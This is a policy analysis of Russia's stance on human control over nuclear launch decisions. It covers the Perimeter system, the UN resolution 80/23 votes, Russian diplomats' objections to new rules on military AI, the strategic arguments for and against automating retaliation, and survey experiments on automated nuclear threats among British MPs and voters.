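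In its May 2026 national report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had applied the principle to "all actions critical to" those tasks. Although the newer text adds "in all cases", it drops "all actions", so involving one person at some point in each task might be enough to satisfy it.

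The table applies each formula to Perimeter, as if Russia had accepted all four.

| Text | What it covers | Crew launches with the leaders' advance approval | System launches by itself after the leaders switch it on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Probably allowed, depending on what "critical" means | Not allowed |
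| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision | Allowed | Allowed only if switching it on counts as the decision |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | The whole field of nuclear weapons | Allowed if advance approval counts as leadership control | Doubtful, but the wording leaves room |
| United States, national report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Allowed if the crew is carrying out a president's decision | Not allowed |

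The Russian wording is the vaguest of the four, though the Western texts are clearer mainly about a fully automatic launch. None of the four plainly forbids pre-delegation, so Russia is not unusual in leaving that question open. Britain went further than its partners in June 2022, when it promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. Yet each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who opened it would be following instructions from a politician who was probably dead, much like a Perimeter crew acting on advance approval.

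Russia's assurance is more unusual in where it appears. The Russian decree names the human who decides but has no rule about machines, and the sentence closest to such a rule is in a diplomatic report. The American principle is in both a military policy document and a law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

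Other nuclear powers have made shorter statements. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for human beings to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control.

### Whether Russia had said it before

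*Messages from Moscow* calls the Russian sentence encouraging and states, with the caveat "to my knowledge", that Russia had made no similar statement before. This may well be right for formal declarations to other governments about nuclear weapons and new technology. The Arms Control Association cites only one earlier Russian text, a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI in general. The sentence was also a modest change of tone, since Russia had opposed a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons the previous autumn.

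The claim is too broad if it covers everything Russian officials have said. The 2020 version of the Basic Principles already assigned the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person. Suchkov had said that people confirm a missile warning, and Karakaev had described a command system that was not automatic. Both men knew far more about nuclear operations than the Foreign Ministry does. But they were describing particular equipment and duties, and other governments could not hold Russia to their remarks the way they could to a report submitted in its name.

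### Putin, Alimov and the Shenzhen summit

Putin discussed the subject on 1 October 2026 in a speech to the Valdai Club, an annual gathering of Russian and foreign experts. Vzglyad's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026) reports that he retold the story of Stanislav Petrov and the 1983 false alarm. He argued that any algorithm would have treated five incoming missiles as clear grounds for an *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, the Russian term for launch on warning, whereas Petrov, an experienced officer, correctly suspected a fault. Putin concluded that things might have gone very differently with AI in Petrov's place.

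His version simplifies the history, since according to Podvig, Petrov was not the last safeguard. It is also doubtful that every algorithm would have failed, because engineers could have written Petrov's checks, on the number of missiles and the satellite's picture, into the software if they had thought of them in advance. The stronger argument for a human is that nobody can list every such check beforehand.

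The speech matters mainly because Putin is the person who would make the decision under paragraph 20. His example came from the warning stage, where a machine can influence a decision without making it. According to the Russian news site Life.ru, he thought human intuition could prove decisive where a neural network would choose the formally obvious option. He called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival. But he did not say what Russia's own limits are, and he had a reason to look careful because the audience included foreigners. In the same speech, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti, he said he expected the decisions of AI systems to become more important as armed forces adopt them.

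On 12 October Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov spoke of "maintaining human control over significant decisions". According to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he was objecting to the Trump administration's new name for AI, which he considered a departure from the principle that technology should serve people. A nuclear launch would surely count as a significant decision, but Alimov did not mention nuclear weapons, and quoting his remark as a promise about launches would misrepresent him. His ministry also prepared the national report, so his remark is not separate confirmation from the military.

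In November a joint pledge with the United States and China seemed possible. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that the three countries were discussing an agreement on AI in the nuclear sphere. According to Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, the proposals included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but Russia was more cautious than China about formal limits and had not publicly joined the understanding between Biden and Xi. 최's *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, a South Korean report, attributes this caution to a fear that limits would restrict military discretion.

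All three articles rely on one Hong Kong newspaper and its unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate one another. The account is still plausible, because Russia described its own practice in its own words in the national report, and that commits it to less than wording agreed with the United States and China would.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Trump spoke of lowering the risk that anyone would use nuclear weapons, and Putin of a joint responsibility for peace, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026). In their declaration, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and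 Hunnicutt, 2026). Any binding rule on AI in nuclear command therefore still has to be negotiated.

A week later, on 26 November, Putin spoke at an AI conference in Moscow organised by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. According to the headline from the state news agency RIA Novosti, he warned that AI could become an even more powerful *oruzhie* (weapon) in human hands. The agency's summary of the same remark instead uses *orudie* (tool), which people could use to create or to do harm, including in the military sphere. Judging by the main points listed in TASS's *IN BRIEF*, much of the speech concerned Russian-made models and the spread of AI through the economy.

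Putin made one proposal about human supervision, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He wanted Russia to define which actions AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may not perform without human supervision. He also wanted liability insurance to cover the agents' mistakes, which suggests he was thinking of businesses, not missile crews.

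## Which international rules on AI and nuclear weapons Russia opposes

Russia has been more willing to describe its own practice than to accept rules written by other governments. In December 2025 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, and in 2026 a senior Russian diplomat argued against new rules on military AI in general. Whether this opposition suggests that Moscow wants to keep open the option of automating a launch depends largely on what the texts would have required and which other governments rejected them.

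### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, began as a Mexican draft. Like most Assembly resolutions, it does not bind anyone legally. Its four operative paragraphs do the following:

1. The Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI.
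2. It urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies on systems that integrate AI. The policies should affirm that such systems will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These states should also inform relevant forums about how they carry out the policies, but voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
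3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which UN disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums should develop.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in autumn 2026.

Paragraph 1 is broader than the resolution's title suggests. The word "including" extends the demand to systems without AI, so it applies to a rule-based system such as Perimeter. Paragraph 2 covers only systems that integrate AI. If the automatic mode that Khalin describes runs on fixed rules, it would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, but Russia could adopt the policy in paragraph 2 without changing that mode. Neither paragraph specifies who must be in control, so officers with pre-delegated authority in a reserve command post would probably satisfy both.

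In the preamble, the Assembly warns that AI-driven decision-making could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to respond, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. It lists technical weaknesses such as malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that an AI system presents as fact. It also takes note of the November 2024 statement by China and the United States and of the British and French policy on human control, and urges other states to make similar declarations, but it cites no Russian pledge.

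### Who voted for and against

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed states voted against it: Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined them. The other three nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. So no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

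The First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, had approved the draft a few weeks earlier, on 31 October, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The committee's own record, published by the UN General Assembly, gives this date and places the vote at the 22nd meeting. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement on the nuclear resolutions made after the voting and also on behalf of Britain and the United States, bears the same date. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 6 November for both this vote and the vote on a second, wider resolution on military AI. The committee was considering drafts on "other disarmament measures" on 6 November, so Klare probably applied the wider resolution's date to both.

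The committee's roll-call shows that Russia voted differently from several of its usual partners. Kazakhstan, a Russian military ally, was one of the draft's original sponsors. Iran and Cuba voted in favour. Belarus, where Russia has stationed nuclear weapons, abstained. The 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France all abstained, as did Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favour.

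The committee also held separate votes on the preamble's list of AI's technical weaknesses and on paragraph 4, which only puts the subject on the next agenda. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Argentina and Burundi voted against both. Their votes against paragraph 4 are the clearest sign that they did not want the Assembly to continue the discussion, because that paragraph does not cover how anyone commands nuclear weapons.

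The United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for the votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The plenary later voted separately on the same two paragraphs. Neither the committee nor the plenary voted separately on paragraph 1, the demand for human control, so no state has gone on record against that demand alone.

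### Russia's own explanation

Russia explained its vote on 30 October, the day before the committee acted. The speech is recorded in the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record, so it is less reliable for Russia's exact words than for its argument.

The Russian delegate said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the broader subject of strategic stability. He said nuclear-armed states should mainly discuss the subject among themselves because it is extremely sensitive. He also called the initiative premature because states had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment would be "speculative in nature" and open to different readings. He urged other delegations to vote no as well.

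The point about definitions is correct but limited. The Arms Control Association also finds no agreed definitions. The four official formulas on human control, from Russia, the Western powers and China, differ enough to allow different treatments of Perimeter. States that were friendlier to the draft raised similar concerns. In the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland, which had voted in favour, said the text did not account for what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. India said humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it abstained, partly because states lacked a common understanding of the concepts.

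But the lack of definitions is a weak reason to oppose this resolution. It includes a request for states to develop the common understandings that Russia said were missing (paragraph 3), and it lets each nuclear-weapon state write its own policy (paragraph 2). Less than six months later, in its 2026 national report, Russia gave an assurance of human involvement without defining the terms. A Russian diplomat could answer that the national report describes Russian practice in Russia's own words, whereas the resolution would invite 192 other governments to interpret it.

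The objection about who should take part probably mattered more. Paragraph 3 creates no new body, but it refers to existing forums in which states without nuclear weapons also take part. Supporters of the resolution consider this justified, and Zimbabwe told the committee that nuclear powers should be accountable to the entire international community. A practical argument for Russia's position is that only the nuclear powers know their own procedures and can change them. But this position leaves everyone else dependent on what those powers choose to disclose.

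In the same speech, Russia opposed a proposed group of experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. It argued that states should work out verification methods only for a specific treaty, once they know its terms. Only Russia and the United States voted against creating the group. This suggests that Russia resisted the AI resolution more because it generally dislikes UN work that starts before states have negotiated an agreement than because it is especially sensitive about automation.

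Mexico had tried to make the draft acceptable by consulting other governments since July and stressing that it created no new body and no costs. Egypt said afterwards that it regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back".

### The wider resolution on military AI

On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States. The resolution mainly arranged informal discussions among states in Geneva. According to Klare, the discussions were to last three days in 2026, and the UN's disarmament office was to summarise them for the Assembly.

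The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Klare quotes its reason for objecting to this one, which was that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France had opposed the nuclear resolution but neither opposed this one nor abstained. They therefore seem to have objected only to the nuclear text, while Russia and the United States objected to both.

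Russia also voted against a third resolution, on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6. The text encouraged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to negotiating one.

The fullest Russian statement from that session is a speech given on 27 October 2025 by Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry official, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025). He referred delegates to Russia's written submission under resolution 79/239, the 2024 resolution that asked governments for their views on military AI, and summarised Russia's position. He called human control over weapons that use AI "an important limitation", but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves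 and that "direct control should not be the only option". He did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", a standard that many supporters of new rules favour and that Iran applied to nuclear decisions when it explained its vote for resolution 80/23.

Vorontsov did not explain what indirect control would look like. He did say that the law already limits the decisions of the person who plans an operation and creates "scenarios" for using a weapon, which suggests that a human could exercise control beforehand by setting the conditions under which a machine acts. Most armed forces would accept that for an air-defence gun that fires only at incoming missiles. By the same standard, an automatic Perimeter would also count as being under human control, since leaders would have approved the launch conditions and switched the system on.

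Vorontsov was speaking about military AI in general and did not apply the idea to nuclear weapons, so his speech does not show that Russia considers an automatic nuclear launch to be under human control. But it gives other governments a reason to ask what Russia means by "human control" when it uses the term in a nuclear document.

He also objected to "summits" on military AI that most UN members, including Russia, do not attend, and accused their organisers of agreeing on standards in a small group and then asking everyone else to approve them. His description fits the conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Russia prefers the group of government experts on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission, both of which work by consensus. The expert group belongs to a convention on conventional weapons, so it is poorly suited to deciding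 who may launch a nuclear missile.

### Postnikov's case against new rules

Oleg Postnikov, who directs the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, explained the argument in more detail in an interview with Interfax on 18 October 2026. He was preparing for a review conference of the inhumane weapons convention, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

His first claim was that existing law is sufficient. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies fully to weapons that use AI. It binds people and not machines, he said, so a commander remains responsible whatever the software does. He emphasized Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire. He saw no convincing grounds for further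 restrictions on autonomous weapons.

Secondly, he argued that governments must study how current law applies to the technology and agree on terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself, before discussing additional regulation. He described the states that want an immediate ban on autonomous weapons as radical and said they generally have no serious programmes of their own. He also accused Western governments of promoting "responsible use" of military AI to protect their lead.

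Postnikov accepted that military AI carries risks but warned against overstating them. He thought the speed of AI systems and their ability to analyse large amounts of data could reduce the dangers. He repeated almost exactly Vorontsov's position that each state decides what form human control takes and that this control need not be direct.

On timing, supporters of new rules reply that the technology will keep developing while diplomats negotiate terms. Egypt called for urgent discussion "before it is too late", and Mexico warned that failing to start could lead to catastrophe. Others say the central rule is simple enough to state now. Klare quotes António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, who told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions".

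By Postnikov's account, the expert group adopted a consensus report in September 2026 that contained, for the first time, a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. He praised the report and said it fully reflected Russian priorities. Yet he considered it too early to negotiate a binding agreement and wanted the experts to continue their discussions in the convention's next cycle, from 2027 to 2031. His position is not contradictory, because a working definition of one type of weapon does not settle what "AI" or "human control" means. But if the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, the new one should have brought Russia closer to negotiating. He also believes that existing law is enough, and if he is right, further work on definitions would not create a reason for new rules.

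Postnikov's argument from existing law is weaker for nuclear command than for the battlefield. Humanitarian law governs how a state may attack and whom it must spare. It has no rule on whether a president, an officer or a machine must decide to launch. An Article 36 review determines whether the law prohibits a weapon's use, and changing Russia's launch procedure would not turn a missile into a different weapon. States also carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them. Postnikov may have a good answer to this, but his remarks on law and human control were about military AI in general and did not address nuclear launches.

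The review conference had to choose between opening negotiations on a binding agreement and continuing the expert talks that Russia preferred. Postnikov said the expert group's consensus rule ensured that the group considered every state's interests. The rule also lets Russia, or any other party, block a text it dislikes, which no state can do in the General Assembly. This difference helps explain why Russia could welcome the group's report in September 2026 after voting against three Assembly resolutions on related subjects.

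### Talks among the nuclear powers

Russia says that nuclear states should discuss AI in nuclear command mainly among themselves, so its conduct in such talks would be a better test of its sincerity than its votes at the UN. Little is publicly known about these talks. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice and enforce it. Pravda.Ru, however, says the same association reported that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and the risks of AI. Both could be true if the five countries are comparing general positions without discussing what each would have to do.

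Pravda.Ru also repeated the South China Morning Post's report of talks between Russia, China and the United States on human control over nuclear decisions, but did not independently confirm it. If negotiators did discuss a pledge on human control, the three leaders apparently did not announce one in Shenzhen.

The usual methods of arms control would not reveal whether a command post had automated its decisions, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. The experts cited in the Pravda.Ru article propose physically separating launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI. Data from intelligence systems would reach command centres only through one-way links with human operators, and a launch would require two mechanical keys. Such hardware would be easier to define in an agreement than "human control", but inspectors would have to enter the command posts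 to see it, and Russia would be very unlikely to let foreigners into the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen.

The article is less reliable on resolution 80/23. The resolution urges governments to adopt policies that prevent AI from starting a nuclear strike by itself, but the article says it prohibits this outright. The article also says, without naming a source, that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it for Russia.

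### What a no vote can show

The table compares the votes of the nine nuclear-armed states with the pledges that resolution 80/23 itself cites.

| State | Human-control pledge cited in the resolution | Vote on 1 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes, 2024 statement with China | Against |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Against |
| France | Yes | Against |
| China | Yes, 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
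| Russia | No | Against |
| North Korea | No | Against |
| Israel | No | Against |
| India | No, but it told the committee that humans would decide | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No | Abstained |

Three of the four states with a cited pledge voted against the resolution, as did three of the five without one. Russia's no vote does not show that it plans to let machines launch nuclear weapons, since the United States, Britain and France also voted no. The Western pledge is also stricter than the assurance Russia later gave.

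The vote does not distinguish states that keep humans in control of nuclear launches from states that do not. This would be true even if the Western pledges were insincere, because they would then be worthless as evidence. A government might vote no because it wanted to automate its launches, or because it refused to let the Assembly supervise its command system, even if it had no intention of automating it.

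States' votes depended much more closely on whether they had nuclear weapons than on anything known about how they control them. Every nuclear-armed state, including Russia, opposed the text or abstained, and nearly all of America's allies abstained. The votes in favour came from states without nuclear weapons, which had no command systems to open to scrutiny. Exceptions included Australia, a US ally that voted in favour, and Burundi, which has no nuclear weapons but voted against.

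Russia opposed even keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked other states to do the same. It also voted against two related resolutions that Britain and France did not oppose. It wants to decide for itself what human control means and to discuss nuclear command mainly with other nuclear powers. These preferences make an automatic system easier to hide if Russia has one, but they would be just as useful to a state that wanted to keep its reserve command posts, codes and standing instructions secret for ordinary military reasons.

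A vote in favour would have been only slightly more informative, because Russia could have supported the resolution and still kept Khalin's automatic mode. The text provides for no inspections and describes reporting as voluntary. Outsiders would have learned more if Russia had published the policy requested in paragraph 2, particularly if it had explained who may order a launch once the president and the General Staff stop answering.

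## Why Russia might or might not automate a launch

Russia has not published who may order a launch once contact with Moscow is lost, so outsiders often reason from its interests. These interests are only indirect evidence. The Soviet Union had most of the same reasons to automate in the 1980s, but its leaders very probably refused the automatic trigger.

### Fear of losing the leadership

An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing everyone entitled to order it. Fear of such a "decapitation" strike is an old reason for delegating the decision to launch, and it isn't unique to Russia. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones left too little time to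 respond to a first strike.

The fear is reasonable, but it supports delegating the launch decision more than automating it. Officers in a deep bunker can retaliate after the leaders are dead, as a Perimeter crew is supposed to do. A government would need a further reason to replace them with an automatic system, such as expecting them to refuse or run out of time.

The time available depends on the kind of retaliation. In notes published on Podvig's website (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2019), Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, distinguished two terms that other writers often confuse. An *otvetny udar* is retaliation after the attack. An *otvetno-vstrechny udar* is ordered after the first nuclear explosions but while other warheads are still on their way. Putin apparently used the second term to mean launch on warning when he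 told the Petrov story, but in Khromov's usage it means launching from under attack.

Launching from under attack leaves very little time. Warheads might hit Moscow shortly before others reach the missile silos farther away, and a reader of Podvig's post suggested that a semi-automatic Perimeter makes most sense in that interval. If a crew stopped to argue, the silos could be destroyed before it launched. This is the strongest argument for an automatic trigger, but it applies only if Russia needs the missiles in those silos. Khromov wrote that the Soviet Union treated retaliation after the attack as its main option, partly because it gave more time to decide. When Soviet planners did want to launch from under attack, they hardened the missiles against nearby nuclear explosions. Khromov compared the cost to that of the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

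Submarines and mobile launchers further weaken the argument that time pressure favors automation, because a state that expects enough of its missiles to survive an attack does not have to fire them quickly. Podvig writes that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure, since a small surviving force could destroy the targets that mattered. But a submarine crew that never receives an order will not retaliate, so survivable missiles do not remove the fear of decapitation.

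Submarines and other launchers reassure leaders only while the enemy cannot find them. *Out of the Loop Again* cites research on whether AI could help an attacker track them. If it could, waiting to launch would be riskier. Podvig argued in 2006 that keeping fewer missiles on high alert, with about 500 warheads on each side, would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

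### Short warning and unreliable sensors

An automatic launch would save the minutes that people spend deliberating, but it would not detect an attack any earlier. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, warning time depends on geography, and new radars and satellites have not fundamentally changed it. Machines already do much of the work of sending an order, so most of the time saved would be time the president now has to think, during which somebody might notice that the alarm was false.

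Automating a launch saves time, which matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning. Podvig reports that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it for two reasons. American missiles were not yet accurate enough for a disarming strike, though they are now, and warning time was too short, as it still is. Putin once described a scenario that sounded like launch on warning, in which Russia's attackers would "simply perish", but Podvig is skeptical of the remark.

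Poor early warning strengthens the case for automating retaliation after explosions but weakens the case for automating launch on warning. Leaders who fear that their radars will miss an attack have reason to want a retaliation system that does not depend on radar, and Perimeter's sensors detect explosions instead. Connecting a launch trigger to radars is more dangerous when the radars are unreliable.

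Damage during a conventional war is harder for an automated system to interpret. Suppose drones knocked out a Russian warning radar. The raid might be preparation for a nuclear strike, or it might have a conventional military purpose. A program that treated the loss as a sign of nuclear attack could start a nuclear war in response to a conventional raid, whereas an officer could at least ask what else was happening.

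### How certain retaliation makes waiting easier

The main argument for Perimeter was that it would let a president wait before retaliating. Suppose he learns that missiles may arrive in ten minutes, and he expects them to kill him and cut his communications. If he doesn't launch immediately, he may lose the chance, even though the alarm may be false. He loses much less by waiting for an explosion if he trusts that others will retaliate after his death. In the interview that Lovegood reproduces, Zheleznyakov said the point of Perimeter was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

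The argument fails if the president does not believe the backup will work, and Surikov said the specialists who knew the Soviet system best did not believe it would. It also fails if the president wants not only to retaliate but also to limit damage by destroying enemy missiles still in their silos, because he then gains from launching early even if later retaliation is certain. Podvig says Soviet planners were not attracted to limiting damage in this way, so the argument applied better to them than it would have to the Americans.

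Even if Perimeter works as a backup, it could cause an unintended nuclear war by falsely indicating an attack. Barrett's paper for RAND lists this as one of three routes to such a war, along with a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Activating Perimeter may reduce the risk of war from an early-warning false alarm while adding the risk of war from a false indication by Perimeter itself. Nobody outside Russia has the data to say which effect is larger.

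A crew can provide this reassurance as well as a computer can, if the president trusts the crew. Concern that a leader would act too late, rather than too soon as Zheleznyakov feared, does favour a computer. *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, explains that waiting for confirmation left too much to the general secretary's state of mind. He might be frightened, confused or too slow, or might dismiss a real attack as another false alarm.

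An automatic trigger would solve the problem of a hesitant leader by removing the leader's choice not to respond. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile launch, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they believed it was an accident.

### What a leader would have to give up

Soviet leaders were slow to let military officers hold nuclear weapons. According to Podvig, the weapons industry stored and assembled the weapons for the first decade, and handed them to the troops only when necessary. A special directorate of the defence ministry took over in 1958. The early ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. Podvig attributes the earliest arrangements to the complexity of the first weapons, so they don't prove that leaders distrusted the officers. But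 central control continued after that reason no longer applied, and a president who gave the launch decision to a machine would be breaking with a practice that began with the first Soviet weapons.

A ruler who fears that officers with launch authority might disobey or join a coup may keep all authority for himself, or he may prefer to automate the launch so that he doesn't have to rely on them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a War on the Rocks article, suggest that claims of automation would be more believable from autocrats known to distrust their military. But the ruler would still depend on subordinates, because engineers have to write the software, and technicians have to maintain it and can alter it. He would also find it harder to check a program than to question an officer.

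The Soviet Union also had a bad experience with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, which relies on an American intelligence review from 1990, the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. This bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN could not launch anything, but a similar program with launch authority could have started an attack based on its users' fears, even if every component had worked properly.

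Hacking adds a danger that 1970s electronics largely avoided. *Out of the Loop Again* describes war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to attack the other side's nuclear command network. Many of those groups used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of them went on to launch a nuclear attack. Disconnecting the network from the internet does not remove the danger, as the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant showed. A network with a human crew could be hacked too, but the intruder would have to fool the crew as well as the sensors.

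### The commitment argument

Some theorists think automating a launch is attractive because giving up control makes a nuclear threat more believable. Such threats are otherwise hard to believe between nuclear powers, since carrying one out invites destruction in return. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

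In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. A leader who has threatened nuclear war can change his mind when the moment comes, but a computer will carry out the threat whatever the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to weigh them. A leader who hands over the decision gives up the chance to back out, so the enemy has more reason to back down.

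But handing the launch decision to a machine makes a threat convincing only if the handover is hard to undo. Khalin describes an automatic mode that, by Khodorkovsky's account, Russia's leaders would have to select. Presumably they could also cancel it, and an enemy who knew this could keep pressing them to do so. If the leaders made cancellation impossible, the threat would be more convincing, but they would give up the control that leaders are least willing to lose.

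The argument is also strongest where automation would be most dangerous. Automation would add little to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Moscow, which is already fairly believable. It could add more to a threat to use nuclear weapons over a conventional war in a neighbouring country, which is much less believable. But the machine would then have to react to radar signals from aircraft and conventional missiles, which are far more common than nuclear explosions and much easier to misread. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, could not carry out such a threat because it responds only to nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

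### Testing an automated threat on British MPs and voters

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine one. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

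In the human version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon by themselves if early warning detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and the agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three studies. In the two public surveys, each person read only one version of the explicit threat. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups. For the second and third studies, the researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which might have exaggerated the contrast.

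| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher when automated (p < .001) | Higher when automated | 38.5% human, 39.1% automated; not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower when automated (p < .05) | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points lower when automated (p ≈ .02) |
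| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher when automated | Higher when automated | 26.3% human, 28.2% automated; not significant |

The 12.3-point result is fairly secure. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. On a standard two-sided test, a p-value below .001 puts the whole 95 per cent interval above about 5 points.

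The MPs' result is much less certain. By the same calculation, their nine-point difference, a net change of about ten people, has an interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two versions on three outcomes for the MPs, and the strictest common correction for three tests would require a p-value below about .017. The published p-value of .02 just misses this threshold. *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the paper, gave about .01.

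The size of the effect on MPs also depends on how support is measured. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that automation moved the average by only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale (p ≈ .04). When the researchers reduced the scale to support or no support, the effect was nine percentage points, presumably because small shifts moved some MPs from one category to the other.

All respondents first read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat with humans controlling the launch raised the MPs' average by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice as much as automation then added. In the first public survey, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit one. A leader can therefore get much of the effect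 by making an explicit nuclear threat, without automating the launch.

Between 42 and 47 per cent of people in that survey still supported crossing Putin's line after an explicit threat. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, automation did not significantly raise respondents' sense of threat from Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. The researchers suggest this is because views were already near the ends of the scale.

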